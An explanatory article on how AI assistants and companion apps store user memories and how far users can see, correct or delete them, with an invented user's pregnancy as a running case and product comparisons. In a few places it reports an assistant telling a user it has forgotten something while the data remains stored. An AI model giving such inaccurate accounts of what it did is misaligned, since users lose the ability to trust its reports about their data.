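# User control over what AI assistants and companions remember

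## How assistants and companions store what users tell them

Persistent memory is information that an AI assistant stores outside the model and brings into later conversations. OpenAI's ChatGPT has had it since 2024, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have it too. Companion apps, which people use for company and emotional support, use it to continue conversations from one day to the next. Users write part of this record, and the system adds extracted facts, summaries and profiles, usually without being asked.

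Users control what a system remembers when they can delete, correct or set aside something in the record and the change lasts. Whether it lasts depends on what the system has stored and where, and a single remark tends to be stored in more places than the user would guess.

### Inside and outside the model

These assistants run on large language models, which consist of billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights during training, and ordinary conversations do not change them. During a conversation, the model works with its context window, which contains the conversation so far and any other text the software adds. Once the conversation ends, the model itself keeps no record of it. To carry anything over, the developer has to save text elsewhere and put it back into the window next time.

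Researchers call these three places parametric memory (the weights), working memory (the window) and external memory (the separate store), a division used in the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025). Where a memory is stored affects how easily it can be deleted. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared memory designs and rated external stores highest for deletion logs, permissions and provenance, meaning a record of which stored items each memory came from. It rated memory in the weights lowest. An unwanted fact is harder to locate there, and removing it may take retraining.

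Persistent memory is kept in an external store, but chats can also affect a model's weights through training. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may train its models on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### The memory loop

Most memory systems repeat the same short cycle. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, describe it for components such as mem0, an open-source memory layer that developers add to their assistants. With the assistant's answer included, it goes like this:

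1. A message arrives, and the system saves it word for word. This is a *source message*: something the user wrote or supplied, in its original form. An uploaded document counts as well.
2. The system searches its store for items relevant to the message and places them before the model. This is *retrieval*.
3. The model answers, with the retrieved items in its context window next to the new message.
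4. A language model goes over the new message, a few recent ones and the retrieved memories, and writes new memories: a fact, a revision of an older fact, a summary of the session. The system indexes these so that later searches can find them.

A *derived memory* is anything the system makes from source messages. *RecMem* (2026) lists the usual forms as summaries, single facts and nodes in a graph. Many products also keep a *memory summary*, or profile, which is an overview of the user that the system writes and updates.

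Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that stands for the meaning of a text. A separate model computes it, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two embeddings *a* and *b*, a system typically takes the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

which comes close to 1 when the texts concern the same thing. A question about prams can therefore bring up a note about a due date, although the two share no words. The embedding is a derived memory too, since the system made it from the user's text. Not every reply involves a search. ChatGPT looks for stored context only when that context is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's help page.

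Because the input in step 4 includes old memories, the system writes new memories partly from old ones. A summary can carry over a detail from an older summary, and the store may not record that it did. Derived memories also add up. When Ameur and colleagues ran a language model over LoCoMo, a collection of long conversations that researchers use to test memory systems, it wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns, about one for every three.

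### Mara's record

Mara, an invented user, talks to a companion app most evenings. In March she tells it that she is pregnant and due in September. In May she tells it that she has lost the pregnancy. Later that month it helps her cancel a leave request at work and claim a refund on a cot. In June she asks it to forget the pregnancy. The app runs the loop above, writes a summary every week and keeps a profile. By the end of June its store holds the following.

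| Stored item | Kind | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Message, March | Source | She is pregnant and due in September |
| Message, May | Source | She has lost the pregnancy |
| Message, May | Source | She wants to cancel a leave request |
| Message, May | Source | She wants her money back for a cot |
| Message, June | Source | She wants the companion to forget the pregnancy |
| Five replies | Derived | Congratulations, condolences, two draft emails, an assurance that it will forget |
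| Extracted fact, March | Derived | "Due in September" |
| Weekly summary, March | Derived | Mara is expecting a baby and feels tired at work |
| Profile line, rewritten in May | Derived | Mara was expecting a baby and lost the pregnancy |
| Embeddings | Derived | One list of numbers for each text above |

Five messages have become thirteen texts, and thirteen embeddings if the app indexes everything.

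Some of these are easy to overlook. The companion's replies are derived memories, and its congratulations in March state the news as plainly as Mara did. Her request to forget is itself a message about the pregnancy. The extracted fact still gives September as the due date because the loop revises an old fact only when retrieval returns it alongside the news that makes it outdated, which did not happen in May. The profile line came from the March summary and the May message, so it has no direct link to what Mara wrote in March.

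Mara's messages about the leave request and the cot don't mention a pregnancy, so a search for the word would miss both, but anyone who read them together could guess. Mara may see very little of what is stored, since what a memory screen shows depends on the product.

### ChatGPT from saved notes to "dreaming"

Mara's companion has every layer at once. ChatGPT acquired its layers one at a time, and OpenAI has given reasons for each change.

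OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. The first version was a list of short notes, which OpenAI now calls saved memories. Willison (2024), a software developer, explained that OpenAI's standing instructions to the model included a tool called "bio", and that any note the model sent to this tool appeared in its context in future conversations. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could tell ChatGPT what to remember or let it pick up details on its own. The notes were not linked to particular conversations, so deleting a chat did not delete them. OpenAI also said it was taking steps to steer ChatGPT away from recording sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked it to.

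OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 account of how the feature developed, returns to two problems with the notes. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember", so it missed much of what came up in passing. Notes also went out of date, so one about an upcoming trip to Singapore stayed on the list after the user had returned home. An OpenAI FAQ, partly reproduced in Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*, adds that notes could contradict one another, as when "I'm training for a marathon" stood next to "I sprained my ankle".

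In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which synthesises memories from many of a user's past chats without being told to remember anything. Saved notes stayed in use because this first version was not good enough to replace them.

ChatGPT's current memory system began rolling out on 4 June 2026, Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026). It makes dreaming the basis of memory for all users. It replaces the bulleted list with a prose profile divided into sections such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, and rewrites entries as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Cost had been an obstacle, and OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve free users by a factor of about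 five before offering them the feature.

ChatGPT draws on more than the profile that users can read. OpenAI's help page describes the profile as a high-level view that may omit details, and lists past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources.

OpenAI tested the three generations of the system on three abilities. The first was recall, measured by whether the model correctly used a fact about the user when a prompt called for it. The success rate rose from 41.5% with the 2024 notes to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026, according to The Decoder. The second was following preferences, such as suggesting meatless meals to a vegetarian, and that score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The third was answering prompts where the passage of time changes the right answer, and that score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

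These are OpenAI's own tests, and they reward the use of memory. None of the three measures whether the system stops using something a user has deleted. The preference test comes closest, since OpenAI counts an instruction such as "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference. But the test gives a single score for all preferences, so readers can't tell how often that kind of instruction works. Better recall also has a drawback for someone like Mara, because the 2024 system would often have missed a leftover note about September, and the 2026 system probably would not.

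### What ChatGPT wrote about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT's memories of real people contain, which OpenAI's scores don't show. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants obtained their chat histories from OpenAI under the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, and donated them to the study. The researchers searched the files for entries by the "bio" tool and traced each one back to the message before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants.

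A memory was counted as user-requested if the message that triggered it contained an expression such as "remember", "note that", "save" or "forget". Only 84 messages contained one, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% of memories without an explicit request.

A keyword test can miss requests phrased in unexpected words, and the examples the researchers give are in English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) partly addresses this problem by using trigger phrases in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, with a matching rule loose enough to catch misspellings. It examined the histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and still found that more than 95% of memory updates came without a request. Both results seem inconsistent with OpenAI's later description of saved notes as dependent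 on strong cues, unless most of those cues were not instructions.

Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label what the memories contained. It marked 28% as including personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as including "special category" data, which covers sensitive matters such as health and religion. Health was the most common of these, and 35% of participants had health information in memory, which OpenAI had spoken of steering away from. The labels are rough, as two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and agreed with the model 74% of the time. The 28% figure also probably undercounts personal data in the legal sense, because the GDPR's definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a note in somebody's account arguably relates to that person even without a name.

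Psychological information, about what the user wanted, intended, felt or believed, appeared in 52% of entries, some of which also belonged to the first group. Most of it concerned wishes and goals, but one entry recorded that the user had been feeling lonely at times despite having friends and family. In Zaman and Hoque's data, condensing this kind of material turned passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

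Dash and colleagues describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what the user said, but that figure comes from measuring word overlap between each memory and the user's whole history, including earlier memories written by ChatGPT. The overlap was 63% with the user's own messages in the same conversation and 47% with the triggering message alone. Overlap is also a poor guide to accuracy. For example, when one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT stored the note that the user likes Nirvana.

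In a second check, GPT-4o compared each memory with the history. It rated 77% as stated in the history or paraphrased from it, 14% as logical inferences by ChatGPT, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some memories were rated low because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o did not have.

All of these memories are saved notes from the older system. Dreaming is designed to work without user requests, so the share of memories that users ask for is unlikely to have risen since.

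Dash and colleagues also tried to give users control before anything is stored. Their tool, Attribution Shield, predicts what memory a message would produce and suggests a rewording that leaves the user out. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o judged the rewordings less revealing than the originals in 94% of cases for one version of the tool and in all cases for the other. The researchers found that the answers mostly stayed as useful. This looks workable for factual questions, and Mara could have asked about leave rules without mentioning herself. But in March she wanted to share the news of her pregnancy, which a rewording would have removed.

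## What a request to forget can mean

In June Mara asked her companion to forget the pregnancy, and it assured her that it would. Between friends, a promise like that can only mean not bringing the subject up, since nobody can delete another person's memories. An app can do more than keep quiet, so her request is ambiguous. She could want any of five things:

1. Remove the message. The app deletes what she wrote about the pregnancy in March and May.
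2. Remove everything written from it. The app deletes every derived memory that goes back to those messages.
3. Make the fact impossible to work out. Nothing left in the store would let a reader conclude that she was pregnant.
4. Stop mentioning it. The companion keeps the memory but no longer brings it up, which is *suppression*.
5. Replace it with what is now true. "Due in September" gives way to a note that she lost the pregnancy in May.

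The app can do any one of these without doing the others. If it deletes only Mara's messages, "Due in September" is still in the store, and the companion can still ask how she is preparing for the birth. If it deletes only the derived memories, her profile no longer mentions a baby, but the messages are still in the chat history, and the companion may write a new profile line the next time a search returns them.

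The *closure* of a message is the message together with everything derived from it, directly or through other items. Even if the app deletes the closure of every message about the pregnancy, Mara's requests about the leave and the cot remain, because she wrote those herself. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026), a study of deletion from chat histories, gives a similar example in which a user who removes "I live in Paris" may still have a message about running next to the Seine.

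The app could make the pregnancy impossible to infer without deleting any whole message. It could cut the revealing words from every text, including the two May requests, so that the March summary recorded only that Mara felt tired at work. But the companion needs some record of the loss to avoid the subject. Without one, it might ask Mara whether she has ever wanted children.

Suppression leaves every text about the pregnancy in storage. An assistant that answers "I don't remember" may have lost the information or may only be avoiding it, which is why *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) calls for checking the memory as well as the answers. Replacement swaps the due date for an accurate note about the miscarriage, which the companion may then bring up whenever Mara seems low.

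The reason for a request often shows which of these the user needs. Ohrimenko lists four reasons: the user regrets having something sensitive on record, the information is out of date, the user does not want it to affect later answers, or the user fears that an assistant with access to other tools will pass it on. Someone who regrets the record or fears a leak needs the text deleted, along with anything that reveals it. Someone whose circumstances have changed may only need a correction. Mara's due date is outdated and she doesn't want to hear about it, so at least two of these reasons apply to her, and they call for different remedies.

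### Keeping, using and mentioning

A user can also let a companion do some things with a piece of information and forbid others. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) separates three permissions that a companion might have: to keep the information, to use it in a particular context, and to make that use explicit. The researchers drew this distinction after interviewing companion users. Some wanted a memory they could edit, and one wanted the companion to ask before using anything.

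Suppose Mara wants a film for the evening. If the companion may use what it knows but not mention it, it can skip a comedy about new parents without saying why. If it may not use the memory at all, it has no reason to skip the comedy. Many people in her position would probably choose silent use, but the companion can't assume so. Guo and colleagues insist that "implicit use is still use", and that a ban on raising a topic does not permit using it covertly. Asking her each time can itself be an unwanted reminder. In their design, the companion asks a single question that is easy to decline and does not reveal the content.

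Deleting something withdraws permission to keep it, use it and mention it. Suppression withdraws only permission to mention it and leaves open whether the companion may still use it, so a product that offers only "don't bring this up" is incomplete. A user may also let an AI use something but not keep it. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten. Some had shared private details to get useful advice on a relationship or a legal problem, and were content for the AI to use the details that day.

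### Two accounts of privacy

Two theories of privacy explain why Mara did not give up her claim by freely telling the companion about the pregnancy.

Helen Nissenbaum, a privacy theorist at Cornell Tech, introduced *contextual integrity* in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters of a norm for such a flow: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information is shared, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". If someone confides in a friend about their marriage and the friend repeats it, the friend changes the recipient and breaks the condition. This violates privacy even though the first disclosure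 was voluntary.

When Mara told the companion her news one evening in March, she was the sender and the subject, and the companion was the recipient. Persistent memory changes the transmission principle. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 12 disabled adults about what they tell assistants, concludes that memory turns a passing disclosure made for one purpose into a lasting one that is available everywhere. One participant kept a separate Gemini persona for nutrition. When they asked Gemini outside that persona where to have dinner with a friend, the reply was about their diet.

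The same participants judged disclosure to two recipients, the assistant in the conversation and the company that stores the information. Mara may be happy for the companion to know something but not for the company to have it on file. In that case, suppression does not address her worry.

The theory does not easily cover silent use, because its parameters describe information moving between parties, and the companion already has the fact. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta urged her to add a parameter for use, and that she was increasingly persuaded because one company can obtain another's data by taking over that company.

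In Sandra Petronio's theory of *communication privacy management*, people believe that they own their private information and have a right to control it (Petronio and Reierson, 2009, *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality*). Whoever hears it becomes a co-owner with duties to the original owner, and ideally the two agree on rules for it. The rules change with circumstances, such as a divorce. On this account, Mara's request in June sets a new rule after a loss. She had set none in March, and Petronio, Child and Hall warn in *Communication Privacy Management Theory* that people often misjudge rules that nobody has discussed.

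Petronio and Reierson also distinguish confidants whom someone judges worthy of a secret from those who need to know it to do a job, such as a bank, whose access ends when the job does. Mara treats the companion as a friend, but the company behind it is closer to the bank. If so, its claim to know about the pregnancy ends when she no longer wants its help with it.

### Five conditions for real control

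Whichever of the five things Mara asks for, she has real control over the memory only if five conditions hold:

1. She can see what the system holds.
2. Her request reaches every copy.
3. The change lasts.
4. She can check it.
5. Unrelated memories survive.

Mara needs to see what the app has stored before she can make any request, because she can't ask it to delete a summary she doesn't know about. What "every copy" covers depends on what she wants. If she wants a memory deleted, it means the closure. If she wants it corrected, it means every text that still gives September as the due date. If she wants it suppressed, it means every route by which the memory could get into a reply.

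A change does not last if the next weekly summary undoes it. Ranking a record lower as it ages is not enough either, because the right query can still find it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory systems, finds that they mostly "forget" this way. But a lasting deletion must not bar the subject forever. The test of requests to forget in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires that a system can still learn similar facts afterwards. If Mara becomes pregnant again, she may well want the companion to remember it.

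After a memory is changed or deleted, the user still has to check the result. The companion's assurance isn't enough, because a model can write "I've forgotten that" whether or not the information is still stored. One participant in Xu and colleagues' study deleted both the saved memories and the conversation to "cover my bases", but still did not know whether the AI could use what the conversation contained.

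Without the last condition, an app could pass by deleting everything. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to forget that they now own four bikes but keep a tourist board's contact details. To do this, the app has to delete both the user's message about the bikes and the assistant's reply, which repeats the number.

### Four hard cases

Mara might have told the companion in April that her friend Ana was having fertility treatment. Even if all five conditions held for Mara, they would not protect Ana, who has no account and may not know the record exists. In Petronio's terms, Ana owns the information and Mara is a co-owner who shared it with a third party. The conditions therefore describe a user's control, and the people a user talks about need some other protection. Labels can make users overlook those people. One of Xu and colleagues' participants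 thought that a category called "personal identifying" information would lead people to think only of themselves.

Suppose next that the companion infers from Mara's late-night messages that she is depressed, though she never said so, and adds this to her profile. Nissenbaum calls such inferences higher-order data, and asks whether the norms for the original facts are enough to govern what is inferred from them. She retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest mentions that the first person to confess to him admitted a murder. Another man then greets the priest and says that he was that first person. Anyone who heard both remarks could infer that this man had confessed to murder, though neither remark reveals it alone.

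If Mara deletes only the profile line that describes her as depressed, the app may draw the same conclusion from her messages the next time it summarizes them. Deleting the messages too would remove conversations she wants to keep. The app could instead store an instruction not to describe her as depressed, but that instruction would itself record what she wanted forgotten. The app can't guarantee that the description won't return while also keeping her conversations and storing no record of it. She should choose which of these to give up, and the app has to tell her she has that choice.

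A request can also be vague. If Mara writes "forget about last spring", she may mean everything from March to May, or she may mean her pregnancy and be avoiding the word. Xie and colleagues distinguish requests about a single fact, a combination of facts, a whole category, an inferred conclusion, a time period, and a fact to be replaced, and her sentence fits several of these. Treating it as a time period removes the cot and the leave request, along with a recipe and a birthday from April, but misses her June message, which mentions the pregnancy. Treating it as a topic keeps the birthday and probably the cot.

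Ohrimenko proposes that the system list everything it would remove, explain why each item is on the list, and ask the user to confirm. That list would show Mara everything from the spring again, so the system might show dates and neutral labels first.

A preview also has to contain the right examples. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (Tonni and Shahid, 2026) describes an editor for rules on when an assistant may reuse a fact, such as the purchase of a desk for a temporary workspace. To confirm a rule, the editor shows one use that the rule allows and one that it blocks. For one typical rule, 36 of the 39 possible previews showed a blocked use that every available rule would have blocked, so that example didn't distinguish the chosen rule from the others. In a pilot, 20 people chose a rule, saw a preview of this kind and predicted whether the rule would allow each of two uses. Ten got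 at least one wrong or were unsure. The participants were classmates and friends of the researchers, and no group saw a better preview, so the pilot can't show that better examples would help. Mara's app should still ask about the April birthday, because the two readings of her request would treat it differently.

Finally, Mara may come to regret a deletion. A year later she might want to reread the conversation in which she first told anyone about the loss, but it has been permanently deleted. Xu and colleagues built a prototype that immediately keeps sensitive conversations out of memory and deletes them after a countdown, 24 hours by default and up to a week. Ohrimenko notes that a system can also mark an item as expired instead of erasing it. Both are forms of *quarantine*, which keeps a memory where the assistant cannot use it until someone decides to restore or delete it. Quarantine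 withdraws the assistant's permission to use or mention the memory, but the company still has the text. A short quarantine is compatible with user control if Mara can see when it ends and end it early, but a quarantine with no end date does not give her the deletion she asked for.

### Should the user decide?

The argument for leaving these choices to Mara is that the record is about her, she suffers the consequences when it comes back or leaks, and she knows her own situation best.

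Being the subject of information does not automatically give someone authority over it. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum denies that privacy is a right to control personal information, and in her later article the subject's consent is only one transmission principle among many. Health officials may learn of a patient's infectious disease against the patient's wishes, because preventing contagion is one of the purposes of health care. Petronio's theory doesn't establish the subject's authority either, since it describes people's belief that they own their information and leaves open whether they are right. But the objection applies to Mara only if some purpose outweighs her wishes, and it is hard to name one that a companion's note of her due date would serve. The law makes exceptions for some such purposes.

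Deleting a record can also harm other people. If Mara uses the app to keep track of her mother's medicines and deletes everything on a bad evening, her mother may miss a dose. This supports a warning and a short quarantine for records that someone else relies on. It hardly applies to the pregnancy, where Mara bears almost all the harm if the app remembers.

The last premise is the most doubtful, because Mara knows her own life but not how the system works. Nissenbaum argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that asking people to consent to data practices fails because it assumes they can understand every fact relevant to the choice. Half the people in Tonni and Shahid's pilot could not say for certain what a rule they had just picked would do. One person Taheri and colleagues interviewed rejected a control on each message because nobody can specify in advance when a fact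 will be relevant. These difficulties are a good reason to give users sensible defaults, previews and a way to undo mistakes, but a poor reason to let the company decide. The company understands the system better than Mara does, but it has no way of knowing what she can bear to hear in September.

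## What current products let users see, change and delete

Mara's companion is invented, but she could have had the same conversations with a real product. Most of the large products let users see or delete part of what the product remembers. The controls differ between companies and keep changing. Since August 2026, Anthropic has rebuilt Claude's memory and OpenAI has added a way to lock chats.

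### Removing a pregnancy from ChatGPT

Suppose Mara had used ChatGPT. OpenAI advises anyone who wants a piece of information gone to remove it from each place where it appears. For Mara that could mean five jobs:

1. Delete every chat that mentions the pregnancy, including archived ones. ChatGPT's controls delete whole conversations, as Ohrimenko points out, so whatever else she discussed on those evenings goes too.
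2. Take the pregnancy out of the memory summary.
3. Delete any saved memory about it, such as "Due in September", which can outlast the March conversation it came from.
4. Delete related files, such as an ultrasound picture, from the Library, where ChatGPT keeps uploads.
5. Disconnect any app that contains the information. If she has linked her Gmail account, ChatGPT could still find the clinic's emails there. Disconnecting blocks future access but leaves the chats that already drew on those emails, and OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* tells users to delete those as well.

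OpenAI doesn't say whether to delete the chats or edit the summary first, but the order probably matters. ChatGPT keeps updating the summary from past chats, so if Mara removes the passage from the summary first, it could return before she has found every chat it came from. She would do better to start with the chats.

The second job is awkward because OpenAI tells users to delete an item from the summary, but the tools it lists there don't include a delete button for a single item. Mara can type a correction, highlight a passage and correct it, choose "Don't mention this again" where ChatGPT offers it, or delete the whole summary and turn memory off. Presumably she would have to write a correction asking ChatGPT to drop the passage, then check whether it did.

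OpenAI says that its "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place. The company does not promise that the references will stop.

ChatGPT's "Delete and turn off memory" option deletes what the summary shows but keeps the chats. If Mara later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may write new memories from those chats. Even with memory off, OpenAI continues what it calls limited safety and security uses of context in "rare, high-risk situations".

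Users need to find out what ChatGPT remembers before changing or deleting it. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources it does not list individually. If the summary omits a user's miscarriage because OpenAI steers ChatGPT away from recording health details, the user could find no mention of it there and still have ChatGPT bring it up from an old chat.

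A Sources list, which may appear below a reply, partly fills this gap. It shows past chats, saved memories, files or emails used in the answer, and users can open these sources or, in some cases, delete them. OpenAI says the list may not show every factor that contributed to the answer. The list also appears only after ChatGPT has used the information, so Mara might discover leftover information by getting the kind of reply she wanted to avoid.

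Deletion takes time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) notes that legal obligations can require a deleted chat to be kept beyond the usual 30 days.

### Claude's list of topics

Claude's memory is easier to inspect than ChatGPT's. Since 25 August 2026 it has consisted of short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit or delete, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* tells users that the list of files contains everything Claude remembers, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes. Users can also ask Claude to forget something during a chat, and the change applies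 from the next conversation.

By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity in memory. A user who wants it to remember a gluten allergy can turn on the "Include sensitive topics in memory" setting. Claude then shows a notice each time it saves sensitive information. Turning the setting off removes the sensitive items already saved. Claude does not save some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks it to.

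With this default, Claude should never have saved Mara's pregnancy to memory, but that depends on Claude recognising the topic as sensitive, and a request for a refund on a cot may not look sensitive. If she had turned the setting on, turning it off would be the quickest way to clear the pregnancy from memory, but it would also clear her allergies.

The setting controls memory but doesn't affect the chats. On paid plans, Claude can also search past conversations through a feature with its own switch, so Mara would have to delete the chats too or turn off search to keep Claude from drawing on them. Deleted chats disappear from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation*.

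In the new version of Claude's memory, deleting a chat does not delete the memories Claude wrote from it. Claude saves each memory during the conversation and keeps it until someone removes it. The older version, which Anthropic still offers on Enterprise plans, rebuilds one summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, so a deleted chat drops out of the next summary. The new version gives users a clearer list and faster updates, but to remove information they now have to delete both the chat and the memories written from it.

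Claude also shares its memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Anthropic presents this as a convenience. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), users can't keep memory on in chat without sharing it with Cowork. A user who doesn't want a remark from an evening chat to influence a report for their manager has to delete the topic or pause memory everywhere.

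### Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026, which required them to use each product's deletion settings as a customer would. Google's documentation described a "manage memory" option in Gemini, but they found it was unavailable and deleted all conversations through the activity settings instead.

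Gemini lets users delete a single prompt as well as a whole conversation, according to Ohrimenko. Mara could delete what she wrote in March and keep the rest of that evening's chat, although Gemini's later messages might still refer to what she deleted. *Position* (2025), a critique of how AI companies handle privacy, quotes Google's statement that deleting activity does not delete conversations its human reviewers have seen. Kochar and colleagues found that only 6 of the 30 AI products they examined let users opt out of human review. Users can also share chats without meaning to, because someone who has turned off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting and then submits feedback gives Google the last 24 hours of their chats.

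Microsoft's Copilot has separate controls for chats and memories. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chat history in the account's privacy settings and then used a "delete all" option for memories in the personalisation settings. A user who finds only one of these menus will leave the other data in place.

Meta says users can delete a detail that Meta AI remembers by telling the assistant to forget it (for example, "Forget that I'm a vegan") or by removing it from a list in the app. It also says Meta AI may still refer to a deleted detail if the user has discussed it recently. These instructions may be out of date, since Jarin and colleagues report that Meta AI and the search assistant Perplexity dropped long-term memory during their study.

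### Companion apps

Users of the companion app Replika can view, add, edit and delete memories in a Memory tab. Replika also describes a deeper system that draws on patterns from the whole conversation history, but it offers no screen for that system. Its help page advises people to remove memories "only when necessary" because deletion may affect what the companion can recall, though a user may delete a memory for exactly that reason.

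Replika tells users that they can delete their entire message history only by deleting their account, which permanently erases everything, including the companion. This is hard to reconcile with the company's description of a memory that works "without retaining a permanent record of your conversations".

Some newer companions run as agents that keep their own files and act without prompting. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) looked at how people configure them and found that some store the system's conclusions about the user as well as what the user said. In these systems, a request to forget may hide a record without deleting it from storage. One memory component, Ombre Brain, uses a formula that scores each memory to imitate the way human memories fade. Such a formula may keep an intense moment the user would rather lose, such as reporting a miscarriage, and drop a detail the user wanted to keep.

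The table compares six products with the five conditions for real control. "Unclear" marks points that the documented controls do not settle.

| Product | She can see what it holds | One request reaches every copy | The change lasts | She can check it | Unrelated memories survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Partly: the summary may omit details | No: up to five places | Only once every source is gone | Partly: Sources may not list every factor | Mostly, but a chat goes whole |
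| Claude | Yes for memories, by topic | No: chats and memories separately | Probably, unless the subject comes up again | Yes for memories, in the topic list | Yes, topic by topic |
| Gemini | No memory list in the mid-2026 test | Not if a reviewer has seen the chat | Unclear | Only by asking | Yes, prompt by prompt |
| Copilot | A list, empty in one mid-2026 test | No: chats and memories separately | Unclear | Partly | Yes for chats |
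| Meta AI, before it dropped memory | A list of saved details | No: recent chats may still supply it | Not always | Partly | Yes, detail by detail |
| Replika | Partly: the deeper layer has no screen | No: all messages go only with the account | Unclear | Partly | Yes for memories, no for messages |

### Temporary, incognito and locked chats

Several companies offer chats that don't add to memory. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't create or update memories. The user chooses before starting one whether it may draw on existing memories, and can't change that choice once the conversation has begun. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular chat and ChatGPT may use it like any other. Claude's incognito chats stay out of both memory and chat history.

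The companies still keep temporary chats for a while. OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Kochar and colleagues report retention periods of 30 days for Claude, 72 hours for Gemini and 24 hours for Perplexity. The owners of an employer-provided Claude account can also obtain incognito chats through a data export.

The main weakness of these modes is that users have to choose them in advance. Xu and colleagues point out that the modes can't protect someone who realises only afterwards that they have said too much. Some of the people they surveyed had confided in an AI while distressed, short of sleep or drunk, which are bad times to have to choose a privacy mode. Mara had a different reason not to use one in March, when her news was happy and she would have wanted the companion to remember it.

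Users can lock existing ChatGPT conversations with a feature OpenAI began rolling out on 20 October 2026. Tronco (2026) reports in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that a locked chat disappears from the regular history and from search, and that opening it requires a four-digit code or, on some phones, a face or fingerprint scan. Messages written after locking may inform other locked chats but not ordinary ones.

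Locking a chat does not remove anything ChatGPT already remembered, and it does not change how long OpenAI keeps the chat or whether OpenAI may train models on it. Any link the user has already shared to the conversation still works. After a permanent unlock, ChatGPT may use the full conversation for regular memory. Locking therefore helps Mara if she worries about someone picking up her phone, but it does little to stop a companion from mentioning September.

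A user who forgets the code for locked chats can reset it, but the reset deletes all locked chats, any memories stored only within them, and files that only the old code protected. OpenAI can't recover them. The reset comes closer than most ordinary delete buttons to removing a conversation and everything derived from it, because it deletes conversations and some of the memories made from them in a single step. It would be more useful as an option that users could apply to one conversation at a time.

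### How much the memory screens show

Companies' help pages describe what the controls are supposed to do. Jarin and colleagues tested one part of this by measuring how much of what a product remembers its users can see. They opened free accounts for two invented people and gave each person 83 personal facts about health, money, family and other topics. They chose unusual details so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. They then used the accounts to chat about everyday tasks, such as drafting emails, in which the facts came up naturally, without asking the product to remember them.

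Next the researchers deleted the chat history, left the memory in place and looked for each fact in three ways. They read the memory screen, where there was one, asked a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", and asked about every fact separately. The table shows the share of the 83 facts that each method found.

| Product | Memory screen | General question | Question about each fact |
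|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% |
| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% |

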